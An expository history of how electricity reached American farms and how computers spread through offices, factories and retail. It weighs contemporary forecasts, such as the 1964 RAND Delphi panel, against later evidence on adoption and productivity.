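The figures for 1924 and 1930 come from *Steps of Progress*, a newspaper item of the time in Utah Digital Newspapers, and the last figure comes from Lewis and Severnini. The others come from Davis and Strickler's *Electricity on Farms in the Eastern Livestock Area of Iowa* (1950), a study for the Department of Agriculture. They leave out farms that had only their own generator.

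Kennelly's forecast was more accurate about adoption than the farm forecasts, but the all-electric household he described was still rare 40 years later. Wired homes used little electricity. In the 1920s, the typical one had a single major appliance and used about 35 kilowatt-hours a month. Only 8% of American homes had a mechanical refrigerator in 1930. Census Bureau statistics imply that homes used 5.6% of the country's electricity in 1920 and 9.5% in 1930, while industry used more than half in both years.

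### The cost of a mile of line

General Electric Digest, quoted by Lewis and Severnini, explained in April 1925 that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but served an average of three in the country.

The table below shows the difference. In a report reproduced by Rural NC History (2014), North Carolina officials in the 1930s estimated that a mile of rural line cost a little over $1,000. The city figures are invented for comparison. The calculations assume that a company needs yearly revenue equal to a fifth of the line's cost, the federal government's test for new rural lines at the time of the report.

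| | City street | Farm road |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one mile of line | $1,000 (invented) | $1,000 |
| Customers on that mile | 100 (invented) | 3 |
| Line cost per customer | $10 | $333 |
| Revenue needed from each customer per month | $0.17 | $5.56 |
| Revenue needed per kilowatt-hour if each uses 35 a month | 0.5 cents | 16 cents |
| Revenue needed per kilowatt-hour if each uses 300 a month | 0.06 cents | 1.9 cents |

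City lines may well have cost more to build, but even if they cost ten times as much, each city customer's share would be $100, less than a third of the farmer's.

The price needed to cover the cost of the line alone also depended on how much electricity each farm used. A family that had only lamps would have to pay 16 cents a unit, but with a refrigerator, a pump and a milking machine as well, it would have to pay only about 2 cents. Farmers had little reason to buy the machines while electricity cost 16 cents, and a company that charged 2 cents before they had bought them would lose money.

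Trials in the 1920s gave conflicting evidence on whether rural lines would pay. In 1923 the National Electric Light Association supervised construction of twelve rural lines to 359 families, and the project lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000. In the same year a power company, the state university, farm leaders and equipment makers in Minnesota built six miles of line at Red Wing to serve eleven farms. The company charged $6.90 a month, plus 5 cents for each of the first 30 kilowatt-hours and 3 cents for each additional one, rates set to cover its costs with three customers to the mile. The organisers expected each farm to use 200 kilowatt-hours a month. Average monthly use on the eight farms with full records rose from 120 kilowatt-hours in 1924 to 307 in 1927, when the monthly bill would have been about $16.70.

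Red Wing is good evidence that farms with plenty of equipment used plenty of power. Lewis and Severnini take it as evidence that companies were wrong to think rural supply unprofitable, but manufacturers had lent the Red Wing farmers their equipment free for three years, and most farmers would have had to buy their own. So a power company deciding whether to build an ordinary rural line in 1928 could reasonably have doubted that its customers would use 300 kilowatt-hours a month.

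### Utilities, governors and federal loans

Private companies decided where to build power lines. They and their regulators regarded electricity supply as a natural monopoly, meaning that building two competing networks made no economic sense. Each town had one utility, and a state board oversaw its prices, according to the historian David Nye's *Comparing the Electrical and Digital Revolutions* (After the American Century, 2025). This oversight protected customers who already had a connection, but a farmer whom the company refused usually had no other company to ask.

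Farmers with a line were also in a weak position to bargain over rates. Cooke (1935) complained in *Electrifying the Countryside* that companies treated the farmer as a small household customer, for whom rates were "notoriously high", instead of as a potential buyer of power. A large factory could get a wholesale price because it could threaten to build its own generator. Cooke advocated public power, so he gives one side of the case. He was right that companies underestimated how much electricity farms would use, but 71% of what farms at Red Wing spent on electricity was for the house, lighting and pumping water.

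Pinchot had expected the companies to behave this way. His Giant Power plan left local distribution to the existing utilities but gave the new power stations and main lines to separate companies under close state regulation. Without these measures, he warned, a private monopoly would spread across state borders, where no single state could control it. If the plan failed, he wanted the public to own the network. Various interests opposed the plan, and the state never carried it out.

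Ford's largest scheme also failed. In 1921 and 1922 he offered to finish and lease the federal government's dam at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River in Alabama, and newspapers reported plans for a chain of electric towns 75 miles long. Farmers' organisations supported the offer. Its opponents included Pinchot, who objected that the lease was longer than the law allowed, and people who wanted the government, not Ford, to develop the valley. The government turned Ford down. In 1933 it created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public agency that supplied cheap electricity to 175 counties by 1952.

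The Rural Electrification Administration, which President Roosevelt set up in 1935 and Cooke headed, lent money at low interest to build rural lines and wire farms. Many of the borrowers were farmer-owned cooperatives. Suppose, with invented rates, that a private company must earn 8% a year on a $1,000 mile of line and a cooperative pays 3% on its loan. The company needs $80 a year and the cooperative $30. With three customers on that mile, the cooperative can charge each of them about $1.40 a month less.

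Over the next 25 years the agency's loans paid for more than 1.4 million miles of line to over 4.8 million customers, or about 3.4 customers per mile. That was barely more than the three per mile that General Electric Digest had given as the reason companies did not build lines to farms.

An early cooperative-era line in Orange County, North Carolina, shows how tight the sums were. It ran about ten miles and served 29 families when it opened. At $1,000 a mile, it had to bring in $2,000 in its first year to meet the federal test, or about $5.75 a month from each family. If membership reached 40 families, as officials expected within months, the monthly amount would fall to about $4.20 each.

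### Cost or vested interests

Hughes blames the failed forecasts on technological determinism, the belief that a technology develops in an orderly way and society conforms to it. In his view, the forecasters overlooked the people and firms that had a stake in the cities.

The lifts, lighting and subways that made cities denser fit this explanation. A lift makes the tenth floor as easy to let as the second, so landlords can fit more tenants on the same plot. Density also made cities cheaper to supply with electricity, because every extra storey added customers to a main already in the street. In California, companies used long-distance lines to carry power from remote areas to growing cities, although the same lines could in principle have supplied small towns.

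Comparing countries and cities gives Hughes's view more support. According to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), his book *Networks of Power* contrasts Chicago, which had a few large central power stations, with London, which had many small ones. Much the same engineering was available to both cities, and Hughes traces the difference partly to the boundaries and powers of local governments.

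Cost still explains the order better than vested interests do. Even a planner with no stake in any city would, with limited money, have wired a street with 100 customers before a road with three. Companies followed the same logic in the countryside. The few farms with service before 1935 were mostly along main roads out of towns, or in places such as irrigated California, where pumps used a lot of power, according to RE Magazine, which American electric cooperatives publish.

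But cost doesn't explain why American farms waited so long. In 1935, 11% of them had a power line, compared with about 90% of farms in Germany and Japan and 60% in New Zealand. German and Japanese farms were smaller and closer together, so each mile of line reached more of them. Cost is a weaker explanation for the gap with New Zealand, which had fewer people per square mile than the United States, although its many dairy farms were good customers. Along with the 3.4 customers per mile on the federal lines, these comparisons suggest that cheaper finance and a supplier willing to serve farmers could have brought electricity to American farms years earlier.

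Neither explanation fits Ford's village factories well. They stood beside their own dams, so they did not need long power lines, and Ford himself supported the scheme. The problem was that cheap power gave manufacturers little reason to move. As the factory evidence showed, power made up at most 3% of the cost of making most products, so any saving was small compared with the cost of splitting up a large plant and carrying parts between villages.

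Pinchot and Mumford could have known about the cost of rural lines. The figure of three customers per mile was in print in the year of Pinchot's message, and Scientific American had pointed out the lack of farm suppliers 14 years earlier. Pinchot took these obstacles into account fairly well, since he said that the benefits depended on legislation. The legislation he wanted failed, but federal loans did a similar job ten years later. Mumford wrote after Giant Power had failed, yet he still expected public-spirited scientists to take control of technology from profit-seeking owners.

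### What happened when the lines arrived

The reformers were partly right that electricity would bring industry to the countryside. In *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2020) studied the spread of high-voltage lines across American counties between 1910 and 1940. Companies tend to build lines where business is already growing, so they predicted which counties would get lines from the shape of the land, which determines how cheaply a river can produce power. They found that in the average county, electrification raised the share of working men in semi-skilled factory and similar jobs by 3.5 percentage points and cut the share who were farmers by 2.9 points. Most of the effect came from rural counties.

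Factory work did spread, but the men who took it up did not become the part-time farmers Ford had imagined. Most power lines that crossed the countryside in this period served workshops, mills and towns rather than farms, which made factory work more attractive compared with farming.

Electricity had the opposite effect when farms themselves got it. Lewis and Severnini used the opening dates and locations of new power stations between 1930 and 1960 to compare counties where rural supply became cheaper with those where it did not. Rural electrification increased the number of farms, farm employment and farmland prices. In the same counties, the urban population fell, along with the number of factories, wholesalers and service businesses, as higher land prices raised housing costs. These are differences between counties. Electricity slowed the movement off the land, but the national farm population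 kept falling, and fell faster between 1940 and 1960 than between 1915 and 1940.

A 1925 forecast that electricity would keep people on farms would have been wrong for about 15 years and then partly right.

Lewis and Severnini also estimate that electricity raised farm productivity by 35% and that rural families would have given up 32% of their yearly income to live in a home with it. The value of an average farm rose by roughly $50,000 in 1990 dollars, while a mile of line cost between $7,200 and $16,000, so on these figures a line was worth building even for one farm per mile. The percentages depend on a model in which workers can move freely between counties and land prices reflect everything workers care about, so they are less certain than the changes in farm numbers.

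Although the benefit was large, private companies did not pursue it because most of it went to people who owned land or lived in the houses, and a power company could collect only what it charged for electricity. Much of the gain was also in housework, which farm accounts would not have recorded. A washing machine saved about nine hours a week, and an electric pump saved the farmer's wife from walking roughly a mile a day to fetch water.

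The electric farm that magazines described came last, and only in part. Davis and Strickler surveyed 461 electrified farms in eastern Iowa in April 1948. Over about a decade, average use had risen from 812 to 2,174 kilowatt-hours a year, and the share of electrified farms with refrigerators had grown from 30% to 80%. Many farmers also used electricity for milking, pumping water and keeping chicks and piglets warm, but tractors still supplied the power for grinding feed and lifting grain. In 1947 farmers in the area spent about $3 million on electricity and more than three times as much, about $10 million, on the wiring and equipment needed to use it.

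Four-fifths of the electricity on the surveyed farms was used in the house. Kennelly's 1890 list of household uses, written to sell electricity to people in towns, was a better guide to how farmers would use it than the forecasts about farming.

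## Computers in factories and offices, 1945–1980

Engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s for scientific and military calculation, and some doubted that businesses would ever have much use for them. Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I calculator, wrote in 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine made for solving differential equations also suited a department store's billing, although General Electric had been using a computer for its payroll since 1954. The Cambridge mathematician Douglas Hartree reportedly said in 1951 that three machines then under construction could do all the calculating Britain would ever need, but this account rests on a colleague's memory about twenty years later.

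Other forecasters expected machines to replace most factory workers. In 1946 *Fortune* published "Machines Without Men", in which Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown argued that wartime sensing and control devices could run a plant with almost no workers. The consultant John Diebold subtitled his 1952 book *Automation* "The Advent of the Automatic Factory", though he warned that firms would first have to redesign their products and processes. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's view that the automatic machine was "the precise equivalent of slave labor", and that competing with it would bring unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. He saw steel rolling and canning, which already used the new controls, as early examples of what was coming.

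For the next 25 years computers mostly did clerical work in large organisations, which neither group had put first.

### From punched cards to payroll

Large firms already had machines for clerical work. A clerk recorded each item, such as one worker's hours for the week, as holes in a card, and separate machines sorted the cards, added up the figures and printed the results. In 1951 the insurer Prudential employed 600 people in 13 punched-card departments and paid them more than $1.6 million a year.

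General Electric's Univac was the first computer bought by a private company, and the first in the United States to be used mainly for administration. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 1954, the company claimed that the machine could pay for itself by working two hours a day on a payroll of 5,000 people. Many companies ordered computers before anyone could check this, and by February 1955 IBM had taken orders for 99 of its large business machines. That year Peter Laubach of Harvard Business School estimated that a dozen or fewer computers were doing business work, with two or three of them in full operation.

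In a 1957 survey by the National Office Management Association, half of the firms with more than 5,000 office workers had at least one large computer. Only 0.4% of the whole sample did, while a third had punched-card machines. Among the largest firms, 56% of computer owners used their machines for engineering calculations, 38% for payroll and 38% for inventory control. Aiken's view of the computer as a scientific instrument therefore still roughly matched its most common use, but that was about to change. Firms waiting for their first computer were much less likely to want it for engineering, and 98% of the owners either used theirs for inventory control or planned to.

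Employer size mattered so much because computers were expensive. The IBM 650, a medium-sized computer and the best seller of the 1950s, rented for about $3,750 a month, or $45,000 a year. If a clerk cost $3,500 a year (an invented figure), the rent equalled the pay of about 13 clerks. Later studies found that a computer removed between none and a quarter of the clerks in the area it took over. Even at a quarter, a firm needed more than 50 clerks doing one kind of work to cover the rent, before paying anyone to write programs. Insurers, big manufacturers and government departments had that many clerks, but most other employers did not.

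Payroll suited computers because it recurred every week in the same form and covered the whole company. Tax, overtime, pensions and union dues also made it tedious to do by hand, and managers could not simplify it because much of the complexity came from the law. Many firms had already centralised payroll, so they did not have to fight division heads over it. Most important, much of the data was already on punched cards. In 1957 the three leading jobs on punched-card machines were sales statistics, payroll and inventory, and businesses used computers for much the same work.

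Firms usually kept their existing procedures when they brought in computers. A consultant advised one company to mechanise its existing payroll system, arguing that the clerks would find the new machine hard enough without new procedures as well. Factory owners had done much the same when they used an electric motor to turn the old shafts.

The punched-card staff also stayed. Richard Sprague, who sold computers, told an audience of punched-card supervisors in 1953 that the new machine could do the work of everyone in their departments, including the head. Almost nobody had yet programmed an office task, so he had no experience to base this on. Three years later, consultants writing for the Controllers Institute budgeted 11 operators for a large computer working three shifts. Many operators came from the punched-card room. At most sites the clerks who punched the cards outnumbered all other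 computer staff combined. General Electric found it cheaper to have three clerks sort the finished pay cheques by hand than to use hours of computer time.

Programming and conversion cost more than firms' own forecasters expected. One insurance company spent $12 million preparing its files. Before ordering a computer, firms carried out a "feasibility study", which compared the expected savings with the cost of the machine and usually counted programming as a one-time initial expense. In 1956 Howard Levin showed that, on the accepted estimates, buying a large computer made sense if it lasted ten years, but neither buying nor renting made sense if it lasted five. Transistor machines made the first generation obsolete by about 1960, so by Levin's test many early buyers lost money.

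Salesmen and enthusiasts had argued that waiting to adopt computers was riskier than adopting them early. W. B. Worthington, a systems expert at Hughes Aircraft, wrote in 1953 that the first firm in each industry to use computers would "run rings around" its competitors, and that few could safely give it a five-year lead. There is little evidence that firms that waited until 1960 suffered for it.

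### Cheques, reservations and the order of industries

Computers took longer to arrive where the data were not already on punched cards. In 1950 Bank of America wanted a machine to handle its cheques. The Stanford Research Institute showed a prototype in 1955, but the production machines started work only in 1959. Customers filled in cheques by hand, so the account number had to be printed in a machine-readable format before a machine could sort them. Every bank had to use the same format because cheques pass from one bank to another. American banks settled on characters in magnetic ink.

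The business computers of the 1950s were poorly suited to airline reservations because they stored records on magnetic tape, and finding a single record could mean reading the whole tape. That was fine for a payroll, which uses every record once, but too slow for a clerk with a customer on the telephone. American Airlines and IBM needed faster storage, a network of terminals and programs that could deal with many enquiries at once. Their system, Sabre, was handling all of the airline's bookings by 1964, ten years after General Electric computerised its payroll.

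The order in which firms first adopted computers depended more on the task and the size of the firm than on the industry. An aircraft maker and a life insurer could both computerise their payrolls in the same year and leave their other work unchanged. *The Digital Hand* (Cortada, 2006) outlines a three-volume history, with one volume on manufacturing, transport and retailing, one on finance, telecommunications, media and entertainment, and one on the public sector. A manufacturer's payroll and a film studio's editing raise such different problems that a single date for the computer's arrival in each industry would mean little.

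Some industries were clearly late to adopt computers. *Study of Advanced Applications* (Wylie, 1971), published by IBM and GUIDE, an association of IBM's customers, contained a forecast by a panel of computer users and IBM staff. It listed agriculture, oceanography and labour negotiations among the fields that would first make significant use of computers between 1975 and 1985. Farms had been last to get electricity because of the cost of running power lines to them. A more likely reason for their late use of computers is that a family farm had no large clerical staff to replace.

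Wylie also described how computers had been used first for separate steps of punched-card work, such as sorting and tabulating, then for whole jobs such as payroll and accounts receivable, and just recently for systems that joined those jobs together.

### The factory without workers

The best-known forecast of a workerless economy came in March 1964, when the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) wrote to President Johnson. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. They argued that combining computers with self-regulating machines, which they called "cybernation", allowed almost unlimited output with less and less labour, so wages could no longer be the main way of distributing income.

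"The Triple Revolution" (1964) reported that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year in 1961–1963, faster than before, and that unemployment had not fallen below 5.5% so far in the 1960s. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. It predicted no significant creation of private jobs once computers reached the service industries.

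The committee knew of the rival explanation, that people, firms and government were spending too little to employ everyone, but rejected it. Within two years the evidence favoured that explanation. Congress cut taxes in 1964, military spending rose, and unemployment fell below 4% in 1966. Private employers added more than eight million jobs between 1964 and 1969. Manufacturing employment, where automation should have cut jobs first, kept growing until 1979.

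The committee could have spotted two weaknesses in its argument at the time. It dated the first visible upsurge of cybernation to 1960, but IBM earned more from punched-card machines than from computers until 1962, so there were hardly enough computers to change the national figures. Its comparison of jobs also began in 1957, at the end of a boom, and included two recessions. Output per hour usually rises quickly as an economy recovers, with or without new machines.

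Factories were harder to computerise than offices because their machines had to handle physical objects, whereas a payroll program only processes numbers. A machine that makes gearboxes has to pick up a casting, hold it at the right angle, detect that the drill is blunt and pass the part on, and in most plants the product changes every few months. Continuous production of a single liquid or sheet was easier to computerise, because the material moved through pipes or rollers and instruments already measured its temperature and pressure. Texaco put a computer in direct control of a unit at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in 1959. Wiener's examples of steel rolling and canning were also continuous processes, and he wrongly generalised from them to all manufacturing.

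Engineering workshops were slow to adopt numerical control. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a milling machine controlled by punched tape in 1952. In 1983, according to the trade magazine *American Machinist*, about one in twenty American machine tools had numerical control.

### The RAND panel of 1964

RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the American military, ran the most careful forecasting exercise of the period. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting, so that nobody defers to the most senior person. They approached about 150 people, and 82 replied at least once. Half of the respondents worked for RAND or advised it. The respondents formed six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war prevention and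 weapons, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

In the first round, the experts proposed developments. In the second, for a typical item, each expert divided 100% probability among several periods, from the next few years to "later or never". Gordon and Helmer used these probabilities to find the year by which each expert gave the event an even chance of having happened. They reported the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. In the third and fourth rounds, the experts saw the group's overall view, and those who disagreed with it gave their reasons.

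As opinions converged, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about 63% of its original width, though only to 73% on the automation panel. Some of the convergence came from changing the question. The automation panel first considered computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and later a machine that could read a standard IQ test and score above 150. Over the last two rounds, the median forecast for the IQ machine moved from 1995 to 1990, and the range between the quartiles narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000.

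The table compares ten of the automation panel's forecasts with rough dates for ordinary use in the United States. Gordon and Helmer ranked the items by median date but gave dates for only some, so a range in the second column means the median fell between two dated items. Several dates in the last column would shift by some years if the forecasts' wording were read differently.

| Forecast | Panel's median | Ordinary use, approximately |
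|---|---|---|
| Tenfold rise in investment in computers for process control | by 1974 | early 1970s |
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1975, for aircraft under control |
| Direct links from shops to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974–1979 | trials from 1974, common about 1990 |
| Office automation displacing 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | had not happened by 1980 |
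| Automatic libraries that find and copy documents | 1974–1979 | late 1990s |
| Automated searching of legal information | 1974–1979 | from 1973 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | about 2016 |
| Automatic decisions by managers and national planners | 1979 | no clear date |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | mid-2020s at the earliest |
| Automated highways | 1990–2010 | not yet |

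The panel's forecasts were most accurate where a single buyer could decide. One federal agency ran American air traffic control and computerised its main centres in about a decade. Computerised legal research needed only one company, which opened its Lexis service in 1973, and lawyers who charged by the hour for research. By contrast, before shops could check customers' bank accounts, thousands of shops and banks had to buy compatible equipment and agree who would pay for it. A savings bank in Lincoln, Nebraska, put terminals in supermarkets in 1974, but such links took about another 15 years to become common.

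Machine translation came late because nobody knew how to do it. An American government committee reported in 1966 that it was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and saw no early prospect of improvement. The error also exceeded the forecasting panel's own estimates of uncertainty. On average, its experts placed the date by which they were 90% confident 1.8 times as far ahead as their even-chance date. For an even-chance date of 1979, 15 years away, that gives about 1991. Translation missed the 1991 date by 25 years, and the automatic library missed it too.

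The forecast that office work would shrink was wrong for this period, as American clerical employment was still growing in 1980. There was already evidence against the forecast from offices that had installed computers. None had saved more than a quarter in the areas they automated, and many firms could claim only that they had hired fewer new clerks. The next section covers the measured effects of computers on productivity, which came later still.

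Nearly all of the automation panel thought that unemployment caused by automation would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Of ten remedies, they rated creating new kinds of jobs the most desirable. They thought laws to protect household and service jobs from automation would be ineffective, undesirable and unlikely.

Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had asked for a single date for changes that would happen gradually. For example, an inventory program that reorders stock might have convinced one reader in 1970 that automatic management decisions were "widespread", while another reader might still be unconvinced today. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), a short RAND review of the forecasts, lists automated translators among those that came true. They did arrive, but about forty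 years later than the panel predicted, and a planner who relied on the forecast and trained no translators in 1970 would have made a mistake.

Later panels used the same method and were also optimistic. Wylie's respondents expected that by 1985 some plants would run essentially without human intervention, and that robots with human-like senses would work in factories. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) quotes a similar exercise by the International Institution for Production Engineering Research. Its experts agreed on 94 events, about a quarter of which pointed to a fully computer-run factory well before 2000. Their median date for automating complete plants was also 1985, although they were writing four years after Wylie's panel and almost 30 years after Leaver and Brown. The experts knew manufacturing well, but people who build automatic machinery probably overestimate how many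 firms will want to pay for it.

Few organisers of forecasts went back to their experts to see how their predictions had turned out. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports an exception, in which researchers asked the participants in a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many contributors had lost faith in the whole project.

### The paperless office and the cheque-free society

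The idea that computers would replace paper is almost as old as the business computer. The head of the methods department at Shell Oil wrote in 1951 that electronic transmission might eliminate paperwork entirely. The best-known version came in June 1975, when *Business Week* described the office of the future. George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, correctly expected to have a screen and keyboard on his desk within 20 years and to call up his files and mail on it, but he did not know how much printed paper he would want. Vincent Giuliano of the consultancy Arthur D. Little predicted that business use of paper for records and letters would be falling by 1980, and that most record-handling would be electronic by 1990.

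Paper use rose instead. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put American use of paper for books and other documents at 850 billion pages in 1981 and said it later grew to 2.5 trillion. American consumption of printing and writing paper did not peak until around 2000, and has fallen a long way since. Giuliano was right that paper use would fall, but his date was about 20 years too early.

Forecasters had good evidence that paper use would not fall soon. Tape-based computers could not look up one record at a time, so firms in the 1950s had them print everything, in report books so large that staff delivered them by handcart. Computers also made each page cheaper to print, and readers without a screen could see what was in the machine only on paper. Paper use could fall only when nearly everyone who needed a document had a screen connected to the place where it was stored.

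Payments followed a similar course. Helmer (1967), in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, called it "virtually certain" that by 2000 credit cards would have almost eliminated cash transactions. Wylie's panel expected a "Cashless/Checkless Society" in 20% of American metropolitan areas by 1985. Americans in fact still used cash for about 40% of their payments in 2012. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has estimated the number of cheques:

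| Year | Cheques paid in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1979 | about 33 billion |
| 1995 | about 50 billion |
| 2000 | about 42 billion |
| 2021 | about 11 billion |

Americans were still writing more cheques every year in 1985, when the cheque-free society was forecast to begin. The number did not start to fall until the late 1990s.

Wylie's panel understood the technical requirements. They wrote that the system would need hundreds of thousands of terminals and hundreds of connected computers, and that a single purchase might involve three or four of those computers. They gave less weight to what customers would gain. Most people paid nothing extra to write a cheque, and the money stayed in their account until the cheque cleared some days later. A card that took the money at once was worse for them unless it was quicker at the till or more shops accepted it.

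Banks had also weakened the case for replacing cheques when they computerised cheque processing. Magnetic ink and automatic sorting let a bank handle far more cheques without hiring proportionally more staff, so the processing cost that was supposed to drive cheques out of use fell just as the forecasters were predicting their end.

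## Computers and productivity by industry, 1987–2005

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms were buying more and more computers, yet productivity was growing slowly, a pattern economists came to call the productivity paradox. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, cites official estimates that total factor productivity in American business outside farming grew by 0.11% a year between 1988 and 1996, nearly two percentage points less than in 1950–1972.

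David published the best-known reply in 1990, arguing that the computer had got about as far as the dynamo had in 1900 and that the changes firms had to make around it would probably take decades too. Forecasters underrate this delay because of what David calls "technological presbyopia", after age-related long-sightedness. They see the distant future clearly but the obstacles just ahead poorly.

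According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), computers provided about 0.6% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. That share grew at almost the same rate as the use of electric motors in factories had between 1899 and 1914. David and Wright warned against treating the parallel as a forecast, since two curves can look alike by coincidence.

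A simpler explanation is that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1998) lists this first among the common explanations it reviews. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 computer hardware earned about 0.9% of income and grew by 17% a year, while software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%. Multiplying each share by its growth rate gives a combined contribution to output growth of about 0.26 percentage points a year, which is hard to detect among the other influences on national output.

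Solow's "everywhere" fairly described how widely computers had been adopted. In the late 1990s The New York Review of Books reported that about half of American workers were likely to use a computer, up from a quarter in mid-1987. But firms had changed little else. In David and Wright's account, personal computers replaced specialised office machines such as word processors in the mid-1980s. They made letters and charts look better, but did little to change who did which job. Many were used mostly as terminals for the firm's mainframe, which left most of their power idle. David and Wright compare this to group drive, which also added new equipment to an old layout.

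### Which industries bought computers and which sped up

Output per hour in American business grew by 1.4% a year between 1972 and 1995 and by about 2.5% a year between 1995 and 2000. Spending on computers, software and communications equipment (information technology, or IT) also grew twice as fast after 1995 as before. Many people concluded that computers had finally raised productivity. If so, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that had bought the most IT.

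In *Investing in Information Technology* (2001), Stiroh compared growth in output per worker before and after 1995 in 57 American industries. He set apart the two that made computers, chips and similar equipment, and grouped the rest by how much of their capital was IT in 1995. He used the 1995 figure because industries that are already growing fast may buy computers with their profits, which would make the computers look like the cause of that growth.

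| Industries | Number | Growth per year, 1987–95 | Growth per year, 1995–99 | Change, in points | Change when large industries count for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of IT | 2 | 8.5% | 12.2% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Heavy users of IT | 26 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| All others | 29 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Productivity growth sped up far more in industries that used IT heavily than in other industries. Stiroh's *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (*American Economic Review*, 2002) traced nearly all of the national acceleration to industries that either made IT or used a lot of it.

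*US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001), by the consultancy McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, reached a different conclusion from much the same government data. Solow chaired the project's advisory committee. The study measured how much each of about 60 sectors had added to the acceleration, which it put at 1.33 points. Six sectors (retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing) produced 31% of private output and accounted for 1.32 of those points. Of the other 53, 28 sped up and added 0.47 points, while 25 slowed down and subtracted 0.46.

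Six sectors produced 99% of the net acceleration, but 74% of all the gains. The gains were still concentrated, and most of the six sectors' contribution came from four service sectors, which added 1.03 points. The industry groups that include chips and computers added 0.29. Forecasters from the 1940s to the 1970s had mostly expected computers to transform factories first.

The 53 sectors that added almost nothing to the acceleration in productivity accounted for 62% of the acceleration in IT capital per worker. Across all sectors, the correlation between the two accelerations was practically zero (0.0073). Stiroh's data show the same mismatch. He lists eight industries in which IT made up more than a fifth of all capital in 1999: telephone companies, radio and television, transport services, business services, non-bank lenders, law firms, film companies and wholesalers. Only telephone companies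 and wholesalers are among McKinsey's six sectors.

Stiroh and McKinsey's researchers disagree partly because they measured IT spending at different times. Stiroh found that industries that already had a lot of IT in 1995 had, on average, better productivity growth afterwards. McKinsey found that industries that stepped up their IT buying in 1995–1999 did not have better productivity growth in the same years. Both results fit the idea that computers raise productivity some years after a firm buys them, but McKinsey also tested delays of up to three years and found no significant link. Weighting sectors by employment raised McKinsey's correlation to 0.26, but it became insignificant without the six leading sectors. IT spending was at best a weak guide to which industries' productivity growth would speed up.

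Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth of the Brookings Institution, who both sat on McKinsey's advisory committee, published a third comparison in 2003 and 2004. For each of more than 50 industries, they calculated how much of the growth in output per worker came from IT, other equipment, purchased materials and total factor productivity. Growth in output per worker rose from 0.7% a year in 1987–1995 to 2.6% in 1995–2001 in service industries, and from 1.8% to 2.3% in goods-producing industries. IT added to growth in services both before and after 1995, and more of the acceleration came from total factor productivity than from extra equipment. These results fit both Stiroh's view that the revival was broad and McKinsey's view that firms were changing something besides their computers.

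### How shops came to need fewer workers

In 1987, the year of Solow's remark, the discount chain Wal-Mart was 44% more productive than its competitors in general merchandise, but it had only 9% of the market, so its lead was not visible in national averages. The table uses McKinsey's figures, which set the competitors' productivity in 1995 at 100.

| Year | Wal-Mart's share of sales | Wal-Mart's labour productivity | Competitors' labour productivity |
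|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 9% | 114 | 79 |
| 1995 | 27% | 148 | 100 |
| 1999 | 30% | 181 | 128 |

The first of the changes behind these figures was the bar code, which an American supermarket first scanned in June 1974. Cashiers no longer had to key in each price, and staff no longer had to put a price sticker on every tin. The economist Emek Basker estimated in 2012 that scanners raised a store's output per worker by only about 4.5% in their first few years. The savings also came slowly, because a scanner is useful only if manufacturers print the codes.

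Scanners also recorded what shops sold, which shops had previously estimated by counting the goods on their shelves. Once a shop's computer was linked to its supplier's, the shop could use these records to reorder goods automatically, and the supplier could plan production around actual sales. Shops then ran out of goods less often and needed smaller stockrooms.

The third change took place in the distribution centres, where suppliers' lorries deliver goods for many stores. Picking and loading goods took 42% of the labour there, more than any other task. Workers with wireless scanners could now follow instructions from software that tracked where each box was, and machines did some of the picking. Drug wholesalers, under pressure from large retailers to cut prices, automated their centres in much the same way, mostly with technology available before 1995. By 2001 only about a quarter of the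 possible warehouse automation had happened.

The last step was to build stores that suited the new system. Wal-Mart's very large stores did not depend on computers, but they let the chain spread the cost of its warehouses and buying over more goods. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) studied census records of individual American stores and found that almost all retail productivity growth between 1987 and 1997 came from new stores replacing less productive ones that closed. Typically, a national chain opened a branch and an independent shop closed.

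In a hypothetical town, ten shops have five workers each, and each worker sells $100,000 of goods a year. A chain opens a store whose 20 workers sell $150,000 each, and six of the shops close. The town still buys $5 million of goods, but from 40 workers instead of 50, so sales per worker rise by 25% even though no individual shop has become more productive. This change can happen only as fast as chains find sites, build stores and drive the old owners out of business, which helps to explain why 21 years passed between the first scan and the acceleration of 1995.

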